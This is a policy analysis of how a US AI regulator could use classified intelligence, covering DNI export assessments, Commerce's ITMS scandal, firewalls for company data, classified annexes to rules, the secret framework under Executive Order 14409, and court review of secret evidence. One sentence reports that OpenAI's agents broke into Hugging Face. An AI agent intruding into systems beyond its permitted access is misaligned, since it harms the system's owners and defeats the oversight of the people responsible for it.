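The narrower definition would suit a safety regulator quite well. A report on a Chinese cluster would clearly count as intelligence, but a report on an accident at a California laboratory with no foreign involvement would not, so the intelligence agencies would have less reason to take an interest in the accident report.

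Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks of certain AI technology exports at least 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce licenses them. The requirement covers American model weights, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. The assessment would have to consider the receiving country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and what would happen if the technology spread further. The committee writes that it knows of no formal mechanism for getting such an assessment to the President and Congress before an important export.

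The assessments would be valuable to anyone studying foreign compute, but they would go to the President and the two intelligence committees, not to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides on the license. The main text would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, so Commerce might be able to get that text without much trouble. The bill does not require anyone to publish it.

The bill also makes no exception for small exports. If Commerce granted 1,000 such licenses a year and each assessment took the full 90 days, analysts would have about 250 in progress at any time. They might produce brief, formulaic reports that would be of little use to a regulator. A threshold based on computing power would let analysts concentrate on shipments that could support a large training run.

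Section 709 would also apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. That could help a regulator advising on an agreement to limit training runs, but the required contents mostly concern exports. The item closest to checking compliance covers how quickly American agencies and companies would notice leaks of technology or export violations. No item covers whether the United States could find a hidden cluster.

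Under Section 805, the DNI "shall provide intelligence and analytic support" to the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, a government development bank that invests abroad, so that all its projects are properly informed. The section would not directly help Commerce, but its wording is the best model in the bill for a safety regulator. In one sentence, it creates a duty to support the bank without making the bank part of the intelligence community. It sets no deadline for individual answers, so a regulator that must make decisions within 90 days would want to add one.

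### The Investigations and Threat Management Service

Wyden's objection has some basis in Commerce's history. The department once had a unit that claimed a counterintelligence mission, and it decided to abolish that unit in 2021.

The unit began in October 2006 in the department's Office of Security and eventually became the Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS). Its official job was to identify and reduce serious threats to the department. It investigated security violations, looked for employees who might betray secrets and assessed threats to the Secretary. It also claimed the power to investigate crimes ranging from espionage to money laundering.

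No statute gave ITMS that power. Its agents relied on an appointment from the U.S. Marshals Service to protect the Secretary and the department's "critical assets". The appointment form was marked "protection detail" in capital letters. ITMS read "critical assets" to include activities important to the economy, which could cover nearly anything at Commerce. The Marshals Service told investigators that the appointment allowed agents only to carry weapons and make arrests while protecting the Secretary or the department's property.

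The Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) describes a unit with 11 criminal investigators and about 1,945 open cases. Only 54 had reached the stage that the unit called an investigation. Many of the others began with letters to the Secretary that contained no apparent threat, but agents searched databases for the senders' names anyway. The reviewers found two investigations that had led to criminal charges.

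Agents also ran names through classified databases without a written standard. ITMS made supervisors and the department's lawyers sign nondisclosure agreements, so managers felt unable to discuss the unit with each other. The department's inspector general questioned the unit's police powers in 2017 and its counterintelligence role in 2018. Commerce agreed to remove counterintelligence from the mission statement but never did.

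The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican staff, then in the minority, gave a harsher account after more than 100 interviews, calling ITMS "a rogue, unaccountable police force". Agents wore face masks and gloves on covert searches and picked the locks of offices. From as early as 2014, they searched employees' email for signs of foreign influence, and they targeted divisions with comparatively large numbers of Asian-American staff. ITMS got much of its money from a working capital fund, so its spending largely bypassed the normal appropriations process.

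One well-known subject was Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and dropped the case the next year. The government settled her claims in 2022.

The accounts differ on counterintelligence and racial profiling. The Senate staff concluded that ITMS had worked with intelligence agencies on counterintelligence operations. Commerce's reviewers, who hadn't finished going through ITMS's classified files, found that agencies had referred cases to it but found no evidence that it used counterintelligence powers. The reviewers also reported no firsthand or documentary evidence of racial profiling in the cases they examined. That finding is not conclusive, because some of the agents involved had left and refused to be interviewed.

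Commerce suspended the unit's criminal investigations in March 2021, and later all of its investigations. In September, the department's reviewers recommended abolishing ITMS and giving its legitimate work, such as protecting classified documents, to other offices.

The scandal also damaged the channel through which Commerce received intelligence. In 2016, ITMS began investigating the Office of Executive Support, which handled classified information for the department and briefed the Secretary on intelligence. The reviewers thought the investigation was justified at first but could find no reason for it to last four years. For much of that time, many of the office's employees were paid but had no work to do. An AI regulator that relied on a single liaison office could lose its access to intelligence in the same way.

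Section 606 would avoid some of these faults by giving the new office a statute, a defined list of duties and a budget that Congress approves. But the department's own leaders would have less control over the office, because the DNI would appoint its director and supply the authority for most of its staff. Putting the office inside a regulator could also make recruiting harder, because AI researchers of Chinese descent might refuse to work for a department where they expected to become suspects.

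### Company data and the intelligence agencies

Companies worry that a regulator might pass their information to intelligence agencies. To approve a model, the regulator might see its weights, its security plans, records of how customers use it and a list of ways around its safeguards. An intelligence agency could use all of these. For example, if officials in a hostile government relied on an American model, the agency might be able to spy on them through an unrepaired flaw in it.

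This worry applies to Section 606, which would require the Commerce office to set up ways for the department's experts, including those without clearances, to share "information and expertise" with the intelligence community. Read literally, that phrase could cover an engineer's account of an unreleased model, though the drafters may have meant little more than technical advice.

S. 4615 deals with flaws in AI systems separately. When the government discovers a weakness in software, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for their own use. Section 710 of the bill would have the NSA examine whether this process works for AI, including for attacks that defeat a model's safety mechanisms. If the regulator's engineers found such a flaw and had to submit it to this process, the developer might not hear about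 it for some time. Developers would then have good reason to show the regulator only what the law required.

Existing ties make the fear plausible. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on the national security risks of AI models that included the NSA. Companies that gave cyber threat data to the Department of Homeland Security under a 2015 law knew it would automatically reach other agencies, including the Defense Department. The bill's pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with developers (section 701) would exempt what companies send back from public disclosure, but the exemption would not restrict how intelligence agencies use it.

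The UK AI Security Institute offers some evidence that developers will tolerate ties to intelligence agencies. In 2023, the taskforce that later became the institute named the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to its advisory board. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Leading American developers have still let the institute test models before release, but they do so voluntarily and can decide what to hand over. They might object much more strongly if a regulator with such ties could compel them.

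### Firewalls and inspections

Chung proposes that BIS keep company reports separate from intelligence work. Congress could require a similar firewall at the AI regulator, with rules on who may see company data and what they may do with it. H.R. 9925 already has a need-to-know rule for companies' confidential reports, but Congress would also have to specify whether an intelligence officer can ever need to know.

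The simplest version would keep the two kinds of work on separate computer networks. Liaison staff could bring intelligence in and put questions to the regulator's engineers, but could not open company files. The engineers would also need to be careful about what they ask the intelligence agencies, because a question can reveal a company's secret. If they asked whether any foreign laboratory has a particular training method, for example, the agencies would learn that an American company has it.

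The Commerce review offers a precedent for this kind of separation. Some agencies interviewed for it keep staff who analyze possible insider threats apart from criminal and counterintelligence investigators. The analysts look at the information first and refer a case only if it seems to need an investigation. An AI regulator could do the same with company data, releasing a particular record for a stated reason without giving anyone general access.

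A stronger firewall would limit the purposes for which anyone could use the data. The Census Bureau, another part of Commerce, is bound by a law that allows individual census answers to be used only for statistics. But Congress lifted an earlier version of this protection for the war in 1942, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A similar statute would protect AI companies from a curious official, but a later Congress could lift it if it considered the danger great enough.

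An overly strict firewall would also be dangerous. In August 2001, rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations kept FBI criminal investigators out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. An AI regulator might receive an incident report showing that a foreign service was copying a model's weights. The FBI and the NSA would need to know at once, and the company would probably want them to. The law should therefore allow the regulator to pass on evidence of a foreign attack without waiting for permission, while keeping the rest of the company's file closed.

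Flaws in models need a separate rule, which could require the regulator to tell the developer about any serious flaw within a few days and before sharing it with an intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies might occasionally lose an opportunity to spy, but a safety regulator that left a dangerous flaw unrepaired so that another agency could exploit it would be failing at its main job.

Someone would have to check that officials followed these rules. BIS's export enforcement office regularly audits its field offices for compliance, while ITMS had no such audits. Inspectors could examine a log of every time someone opened a company file, and interview the engineers about what intelligence officers had asked them.

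An inspector general alone would be a weak safeguard, given how little changed at Commerce after the warnings in 2017 and 2018. The Senate staff blamed the inspector general for not pursuing the matter, and the department's reviewers blamed managers for not acting. Congress could require the regulator to answer each finding within 60 days and send both to the committees that oversee Commerce. If an inspector found that an intelligence officer had read a company's file without a valid reason, the company should be told, even if the officer's identity and assignment had to stay secret.

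## Transparency duties and classified annexes to rules

A regulator that has intelligence must still follow the openness laws that bind nearly every federal agency. Most of these laws make exceptions for classified information, but notice and comment, the procedure by which agencies make rules, has no exemption specifically for secret evidence.

### Which duties yield to classification

| Duty | Main source | Effect of classification |
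|---|---|---|
| Propose rules and take public comment | Administrative Procedure Act (APA), 5 U.S.C. 553 | None in itself, but there are exceptions for military or foreign affairs functions and for "good cause" |
| Disclose the data behind a proposed rule | Court decisions under the APA | Unsettled |
| Publish binding rules | 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1) | Removes the duty to publish, but enforcement may then fail |
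| Release records on request | Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Exemptions 1 and 3 allow withholding |
| Meet in public | Government in the Sunshine Act | Members may close the meeting |
| Report to Congress | Congressional Review Act and the regulator's own statute | Moves the secret part to an annex |

Under the APA, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments (often for 30 to 60 days), and explains the final version. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The agency can skip these steps for good cause if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In January 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules without comment so that it could revoke the certificates of pilots whom another agency judged to be security threats. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the risk of further attacks as good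 cause. The same argument would be hard to make for a compute threshold that the regulator reviews every two years.

Courts have added a duty to disclose the studies behind a proposal. In 1973 the same court objected to a pollution rule for cement plants because only the agency knew critical data. In 2008 it told the Federal Communications Commission to release the redacted parts of staff studies on radio interference. Neither case involved classified material. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in the 2008 case that the duty has no basis in the APA's text. He now sits on the Supreme Court, so the duty may not last, but a new regulator would be rash to assume it will end.

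Two FOIA exemptions would let the regulator withhold intelligence. Exemption 1 covers information that is properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the National Security Act's protection of intelligence sources and methods, which can apply even to unclassified records. A statute passed after October 2009 qualifies only if it cites Exemption 3 by number, a requirement that the drafters of a secrecy clause for the AI regulator could easily overlook. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the mere existence of a record is secret, as it might be for a report on one particular Chinese cluster, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record.

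If Congress created a commission instead of an Under Secretary, who could decide in private, the commissioners would have to deliberate in public. They could vote to close a discussion of classified material, but would have to announce the closure and keep a full transcript or recording.

Congress is the easiest body to inform about classified material, because its committees can receive and store it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the GAO before the rule takes effect. The act has no express exception for classified rules. A requirement withheld from the public should therefore still reach Congress, though it may not reach the members best placed to judge it.

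### Foreign affairs and export controls

The APA exempts rules from notice and comment to the extent that they involve "a military or foreign affairs function". This exception depends on what the agency is doing, not on the source of its evidence, so a rule does not qualify just because Chinese compute influenced it. Requiring a San Francisco company to test its model is domestic regulation even if a satellite photograph prompted the requirement.

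Courts have also read the exception narrowly. In a 1980 case about Iranians living in the United States during the hostage crisis, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals limited it to situations where public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". Secretary of State Marco Rubio took a much broader view in March 2025, determining that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border were a foreign affairs function. If the courts accepted that view, a rule about foreigners' access to American models might be exempt from notice and comment.

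BIS has far more freedom because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of the APA, including notice and comment and the ordinary provisions for court review. However, the part of the act on emerging technologies restores a comment period. BIS's first sweeping controls on AI chips for China began to take effect the day it released them in October 2022, and it asked for comments afterward.

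Suppose BIS and the AI regulator read the same secret report that chips are reaching a Chinese laboratory through Malaysia. BIS could impose a new license requirement within days and explain it in a paragraph about national security, without having to justify its evidence as an ordinary regulator does. To tighten a safety rule in response, the AI regulator would have to propose the change, disclose its data, respond to public comments and probably defend the rule in court.

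The 2018 act leaves in force section 552, which contains both FOIA and the duty to publish binding rules. BIS can therefore keep the reasons for its rules secret much more easily than the rules themselves.

Congress could give the AI regulator the same exemption. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists accelerated rulemaking among the novel legal questions a government must confront before it constrains dangerous AI. A regulator with BIS's powers could respond to an intelligence report in days. But export controls mostly restrict dealings with foreigners, an area where courts give the President wide latitude, while the regulator would decide what American companies could sell to American hospitals. A narrower exemption could preserve most of the speed by covering only temporary rules, which would lapse after six months unless the regulator had taken comments by then.

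### "Is informed" letters

BIS's regulations also let it skip a general rule and notify a single company that certain exports require a license, using an "is informed" letter. An official may give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

Nvidia received such a notice on August 26, 2022, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public found out five days later because Nvidia told its investors. The general rule came in October. In April 2025, another notice restricted sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

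A letter raises a problem of secret law for everyone except the company that receives it, which has read it. A competitor may be free to sell a similar chip, or may have its own letter with different terms, and nobody outside BIS can compare how the two companies are treated. A privately held company with no duty to inform investors might never mention its letter.

The Commerce directive that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 likewise went to one company. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which seeks government records on AI, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that BIS had never used the underlying export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. At first, only "trusted partners" designated by government agencies regained access to one of the models. BIS lifted the controls on June 30, but the government has not published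 the partners' names.

An AI safety regulator might well want to act that quickly. It could send a similar letter based on a secret report about a foreign laboratory, and the public might see only that a model was no longer available. H.R. 9925 would bar BIS from citing imminent catastrophic risk as the ground for such a letter, because it reserves that ground for the Secretary's emergency orders. BIS might still send one by describing the same danger as an ordinary export-control concern.

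### Three kinds of classified annex

In 1934, as a case over an oil regulation headed to the Supreme Court, government lawyers discovered that an amendment had mistakenly deleted the provision they were relying on. There was no official publication where anyone could look up the regulation's current text. Congress created the Federal Register the following year.

5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1) requires agencies to publish rules of general applicability in the Federal Register. If an agency fails to publish such a rule, it may not require people to follow the rule or penalize them for breaking it unless they have "actual and timely notice" of its terms. Whether a classified annex is compatible with this protection depends on what the annex contains.

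An annex that contains only evidence is the easiest to defend. For example, a public rule might require hardware inspections, while its annex describes a foreign service's tampering with power equipment. Every developer can read and obey the rule, which satisfies section 552(a)(1). But a developer who thinks inspections are a waste of money cannot comment on the evidence in the annex. Unless the public evidence is enough to support the rule, a court has to decide how much the secret evidence can count.

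Rules are harder to enforce fairly when their technical details are classified. A public standard might require developers to protect their weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service, while a classified annex lists the attack methods that the defenses must withstand. A developer that has received the annex has actual notice of it. But a company normally needs a facility clearance to keep classified documents, and the government examines foreign ownership before granting one, so a startup with investors from the Persian Gulf might wait a long time. Even at a large developer, the two or three cleared employees might be unable to tell the engineers what to build. The regulator could enforce the public standard against a company that had not seen the annex, but it could not fairly penalize the company for failing to defend against a method listed only there.

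A binding annex imposes duties that have no counterpart in the public text. For instance, a rule might forbid developers from training any model above "the limit stated in the annex". Only a company that had read the annex could be held to the limit, so two developers doing the same thing would have different legal obligations if only one of them had read it. A new entrant might not know that it needed to ask for the annex.

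FOIA's exemptions apply to all of section 552, including the duty to publish rules. A government lawyer could therefore argue that nobody was "required" to publish a properly classified annex, so the section's protection for people without notice never applied to it. The statute's wording allows this reading, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process separately requires fair warning before a penalty. In 1995, the appeals court in Washington threw out an environmental fine because the company could not have known how the agency interpreted its own rule.

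Actual notice can be quite limited, however. In 2002 John Gilmore, a software entrepreneur, refused to show identification at two California airports. Airline staff told him about the requirement, but the government would not let him read the policy behind it. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him in 2006, partly because he had been told what he had to do to board. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a 40-page list of cyber defenses than to an instruction to show identification.

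Secret law can also fail politically. For years the government collected Americans' telephone records under a classified interpretation of the Patriot Act, using secret court orders that compelled phone companies to hand them over. Senator Wyden warned in 2011 that people would be angry when they found out. The public found out in 2013 and was angry, and two years later Congress ended the bulk collection and required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court.

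### The nuclear "design basis threat"

The closest existing model for a technical annex is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on the "design basis threat", the hypothetical attack that a nuclear plant's own security must be able to defeat. The public text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may strike at several entry points and may have help from an insider. They can carry automatic weapons and explosives. The rule also covers bombs delivered by land or water, and cyberattacks.

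The commission leaves out the figures most useful to an attacker, such as how many assailants and how large a truck bomb a plant must be able to defend against. It puts these in restricted documents for plant operators and others with a need to know. Much of the detail for power plants counts as "safeguards information", a category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. This information is unclassified, so a plant's security manager can read it after a background check, without a clearance, but unauthorized disclosure can be a crime. The commission can thus turn intelligence into instructions that plant employees are allowed to read and follow.

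An AI regulator would need a new statute to do the same. The regulator could then send a developer's engineers an instruction such as "Protect the cooling system's network from these six techniques" as protected but unclassified information, provided the originating agency agreed that it no longer revealed how anyone had learned of the techniques.

The nuclear rule took its present form after the September 11 attacks. In April 2003 the commission raised the standard through orders to plant operators, without public comment. In 2005 Congress told the commission to revise the standard by rulemaking and to consider a list of factors, including attacks from the air. The commission published a proposal that November and, in March 2007, a final rule that did not require plants to defend against aircraft.

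The advocacy group Public Citizen and others challenged this omission in the Ninth Circuit and lost in July 2009. The court accepted the commission's view that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop an air attack, and that this was a job for the military and other federal agencies.

The decision gives limited help to a regulator that wants a technical annex. Public Citizen could challenge the omission of aircraft because it was visible in the public text. The group had no comparable way to argue that the plants should prepare for 12 attackers rather than 8 (both numbers are invented). The court also did not settle whether an operator could be punished under a figure the operator had never seen.

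In 2006 the GAO reported that the commission's threat staff had proposed including certain weapons in the undisclosed part of the standard, then removed some of them after hearing from the nuclear industry. The GAO thought this made the standard appear to be based on what the industry found feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself. Companies had seen a draft that the public could not see, and the GAO could examine the changes only because its auditors had access to restricted material.

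The commission does test whether the secret standard works, by staging a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. An AI regulator could similarly hire people to try to steal a developer's weights, which would give Congress some evidence about a standard that outsiders cannot read.

### Executive Order 14409

AI policy already has something close to a classified annex. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which orders several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order otherwise leaves undefined.

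The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among the officials consulted on this decision. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model. Developers and researchers may see the government's assessments "as appropriate".

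The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework by August 1. It lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The order does not describe the framework as classified, and it states that the section does not authorize a mandatory license. Just Security points out that the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without a statute.

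The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in this design. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The report also notes that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

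On August 3, a White House official announced that the AI model evaluation framework was finished but would not describe it. The official suggested that the government did not have to show the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4, companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended a private briefing in Washington (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

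Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its complaint seeks only the framework's text, terms of participation, participants and legal basis, not the classified benchmark or threshold. By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

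On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for itself and three other agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for this document and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

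The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official implied in August. The framework may contain a few classified lines, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request, but only with the personal involvement of the agency's leadership or its senior classification official. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

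Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legal advice, also seems hard to apply. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies could not use it to hide their working law, and the government has already gone through the framework with outside companies. The government can argue that a voluntary framework is not law. That argument might succeed in court, but it would then be harder to treat a company's refusal to take part as a violation.

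### Criticisms of the framework and the case for secrecy

Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework's release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objects to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

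Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A small developer that did not attend the briefing cannot prepare for a review whose terms it does not know. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, raises the possibility of political favoritism, such as one party's national committee becoming a trusted partner before an election while the other is refused. It also questions whether the program is voluntary. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration later approved a broad launch.

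Another complaint is that secrecy slows safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers studying this kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

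The administration has not explained its reasons in detail, but there is a serious case for keeping the benchmark secret. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on real software. If the questions were published, developers could train a model to answer them, which would make its score meaningless, or to fail them. A list of the skills that alarm the NSA might also help a foreign intelligence service work out which defenses the agency considers weak.

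These reasons for secrecy apply less strongly to the threshold, and hardly at all to procedure. Keeping the threshold secret might stop foreign laboratories from learning it, but developers who know it can still design a model to fall just below it. It is hard to see how an enemy could exploit knowing when the 30-day period starts or how a company can appeal.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. Her precedent is export control, where for decades the government published performance limits for computers and key lengths for encryption but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. She wants reviews to have a maximum length and to end in release by default. Developers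 would get written reasons, redacted only where national security requires it, and the public would get yearly statistics.

This is a technical annex under a public standard, and it is probably the best design for a mandatory program. The June order is closer to a binding annex, because the threshold is classified. The difference matters little under section 552(a)(1) as long as participation is truly voluntary, because no one is penalized for failing to follow an optional rule. If Congress made the same review compulsory without changing its design, a developer that had never seen the threshold would have a strong defense against any penalty.

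In NSPM-11, the President's June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House announced that a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" would follow within 90 days, by early September. The annex accompanies instructions to government agencies, so it does not raise the same problem of secret rules for the public. It could still affect contractors if it changes what agencies require of them. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for publication where appropriate, which would allow a public method with a secret supplement.

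### A rule for the cluster case

In the hypothetical cluster case, the regulator could not wait until the intelligence arrived to write a rule for the 90-day delay. A 60-day comment period and the usual 30 days before a rule takes effect would use up all 90 days, even if officials answered the comments immediately. The rule would have to exist already, and the intelligence would affect only how the regulator applied it.

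The public text might provide, in outline:

1. The rule covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations that can break into a defended hospital network without expert help. The regulator publishes a general description of the test.
2. The developer of a covered model may release it only to vetted defenders for up to 90 days. The restriction then ends unless the regulator extends it in a written decision.
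3. The regulator must lift the restriction early if it finds that criminals could do more than 60 percent of the harm anyway, using foreign models.
4. The developer receives the decision and the unclassified reasons within five days. Its cleared employees may read the annex in a secure room if the originating agencies agree.
5. The annex may not create any duty that is missing from the public text.
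6. The regulator publishes yearly figures on restrictions, their length and their outcome. It sends each annex to the committees that oversee it and to the intelligence committees.

The evidence part of the annex would include the estimate of the foreign run with its full range, what analysts know about the laboratory's release plans, and any dissent. The technical part would contain the test questions. The usual rules on derivative classification and originator control would apply to both parts.

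H.R. 9925 would not authorize this rule, because it lets the government restrict a model only in an emergency. An approval law like the MONITOR Act might authorize it, if Congress let the regulator consider foreign models. The 60 percent cutoff comes from the earlier example. In a real rulemaking, commenters would dispute the harm and cost figures behind it, and could do so without seeing any intelligence.

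The rule should pass the test in section 552(a)(1) because a developer could learn all its duties from the Federal Register. A decision about one model would be an order, not a new rule, so the regulator would not have to take public comments again. The developer could still challenge the secret estimate in court.

Publishing the cutoff also risks exposing the intelligence source. If the regulator lifted a restriction on day 20 and cited paragraph 3, the foreign laboratory would learn that American officials expected it to release a comparable model soon, and it might look for the leak. The regulator could make the timing less revealing by reviewing every restriction on days 30 and 60 and allowing early release for other reasons, such as better safeguards. It would then have to decide how vague its public explanation could be. If it announced only that "the conditions for release are met,"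 it would protect the source, but competitors could not tell whether the company had fixed its model or the regulator had learned that a comparable foreign model was coming.

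## Court review of decisions based on secret evidence

A developer that lost 90 days of sales to the restriction in the cluster case could sue. Suppose that on day 20 it asks the regulator to lift the restriction early, citing press reports that the foreign laboratory is about to publish its model. The regulator refuses because a source inside the laboratory has told an intelligence agency that the model is reserved for that country's government. The developer would be challenging a decision based on evidence it cannot see, and a judge would have to decide how much weight the court may give that evidence.

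### How a judge reads a secret record

Courts usually review an agency's decision without a trial. They look at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. They ask whether the agency considered what mattered, explained itself and had "substantial evidence" for its findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. This is a fairly low bar. If part of the record is classified, the case runs roughly like this:

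1. The regulator prepares the full record and a redacted version. The agencies that supplied the intelligence check the redactions.
2. The company receives the redacted version and bases its arguments on it.
3. Government lawyers deliver the full version to the court through a security officer, usually with a sworn statement about the harm that disclosure would do.
4. The judge may read the full version without the company present, which lawyers call ex parte, in camera review. Federal judges need no clearance, but their clerks do.
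5. The judge rules, and may put any discussion of the secret material in a sealed opinion.

Judges often skip the fourth step if the redacted version is enough to settle the case. Under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, so government lawyers cannot rescue a weak order with a better reason later. The wording of an order can therefore matter as much as the intelligence behind it.

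### Decisions that stood on public evidence

The FCC prepared well for court review when it revoked China Telecom's American licenses in November 2021. It had classified evidence from electronic surveillance of the company, but its *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) based the decision on "the totality of the extensive unclassified record alone" and cited the classified evidence only as further support.

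The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the commission's account. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), Judge Edwards wrote that the court had given the classified record no weight. The public evidence was strong because the company did not dispute most of it. The Chinese government ultimately owned China Telecom, Chinese law required such companies to cooperate with state cyber inspections, and the company was technically able to reroute American traffic through China. The court also held that the company was not entitled to a live hearing because it had already filed more than 130 pages of argument.

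An AI regulator could write its orders the same way when the public evidence is good enough. In the cluster case it isn't, because the only public evidence about the laboratory's plans is press reports, which favor the company.

The TikTok litigation also ended without a ruling on secret evidence. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The government filed classified evidence to defend the law. According to Lawfare, TikTok proposed a special master, an expert whom a court appoints to help with a case, as a way to reduce the unfairness of secret filings. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law based on the public filings and denied TikTok's request as moot.

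In January, the Supreme Court (2025) agreed and noted that its decision in the TikTok case did not rely on the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*). He thought there might be a fair way to handle such evidence and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules consider the question.

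The TikTok case is of limited help to a regulator, because an agency has to compile a record before it acts and Congress can pass a law without one. It is more useful as a guide to how far judges defer to the government on security. TikTok had offered to let the software company Oracle inspect its source code, but the government doubted that Oracle could do this well enough. The D.C. Circuit treated the disagreement as a matter of judgment rather than fact, so it would not overrule the government. A judge might likewise defer to a regulator's forecast that criminals could do less than 60 percent of the harm with foreign models. A company would have a better chance of contesting the number of chips in a data center, because that is a question of fact.

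Judges may defer less readily to a safety regulator than to the President or the Pentagon. In *The National Security Administrative State*, Georgetown law professor Laura Donohue (2026) argues that courts have become less willing to defer in areas that touch on national security. She cites a 2021 case in which a judge blocked the Defense Department from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge was "somewhat skeptical" that the case involved weighty security interests.

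### DJI and the redacted reason

A case about the current version of that list shows what happens when an agency redacts too much. The Defense Department put DJI, a Chinese drone maker, on its January 2025 list. Both sides agreed that this required finding both that DJI was receiving Chinese government assistance through programs connected to military planning and that it was contributing to China's defense industry.

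In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on August 14, Judge Garcia (2026) upheld the first finding, accepting a news article as sufficient evidence. According to the article, a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 technology centers that enjoy subsidies and tax benefits.

For the second finding, the department had redacted everything except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using evidence from elsewhere in the public record and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court reversed this part of the ruling because nobody outside the government knew the department's actual reason. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified record and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should see any of it.

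A regulator should publish at least the conclusion that the intelligence supports. For example, a court can review the reason "The foreign laboratory is unlikely to release a comparable model within 90 days" even if all the evidence for it is secret. The agency that produced the intelligence might object to publishing even this one sentence, because it reveals something about American intelligence.

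### Public reasons with secret evidence

In May 2022 the Treasury Department's sanctions office froze Kamaluddin Nabizada's American assets for allegedly helping the Qods Force, a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, to sell oil. The public papers gave this reason, but Nabizada did not know the evidence behind it. When he challenged the decision, Judge Amir Ali read the full record privately and found substantial evidence in the classified part, according to the opinion in LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026).

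Nabizada had disputed several statements in Treasury's press release, including claims about a company he once managed, a diplomatic post and a bank scandal. Treasury replied that none of these was the basis for its decision, which meant he had been able to argue only about details that did not affect the outcome.

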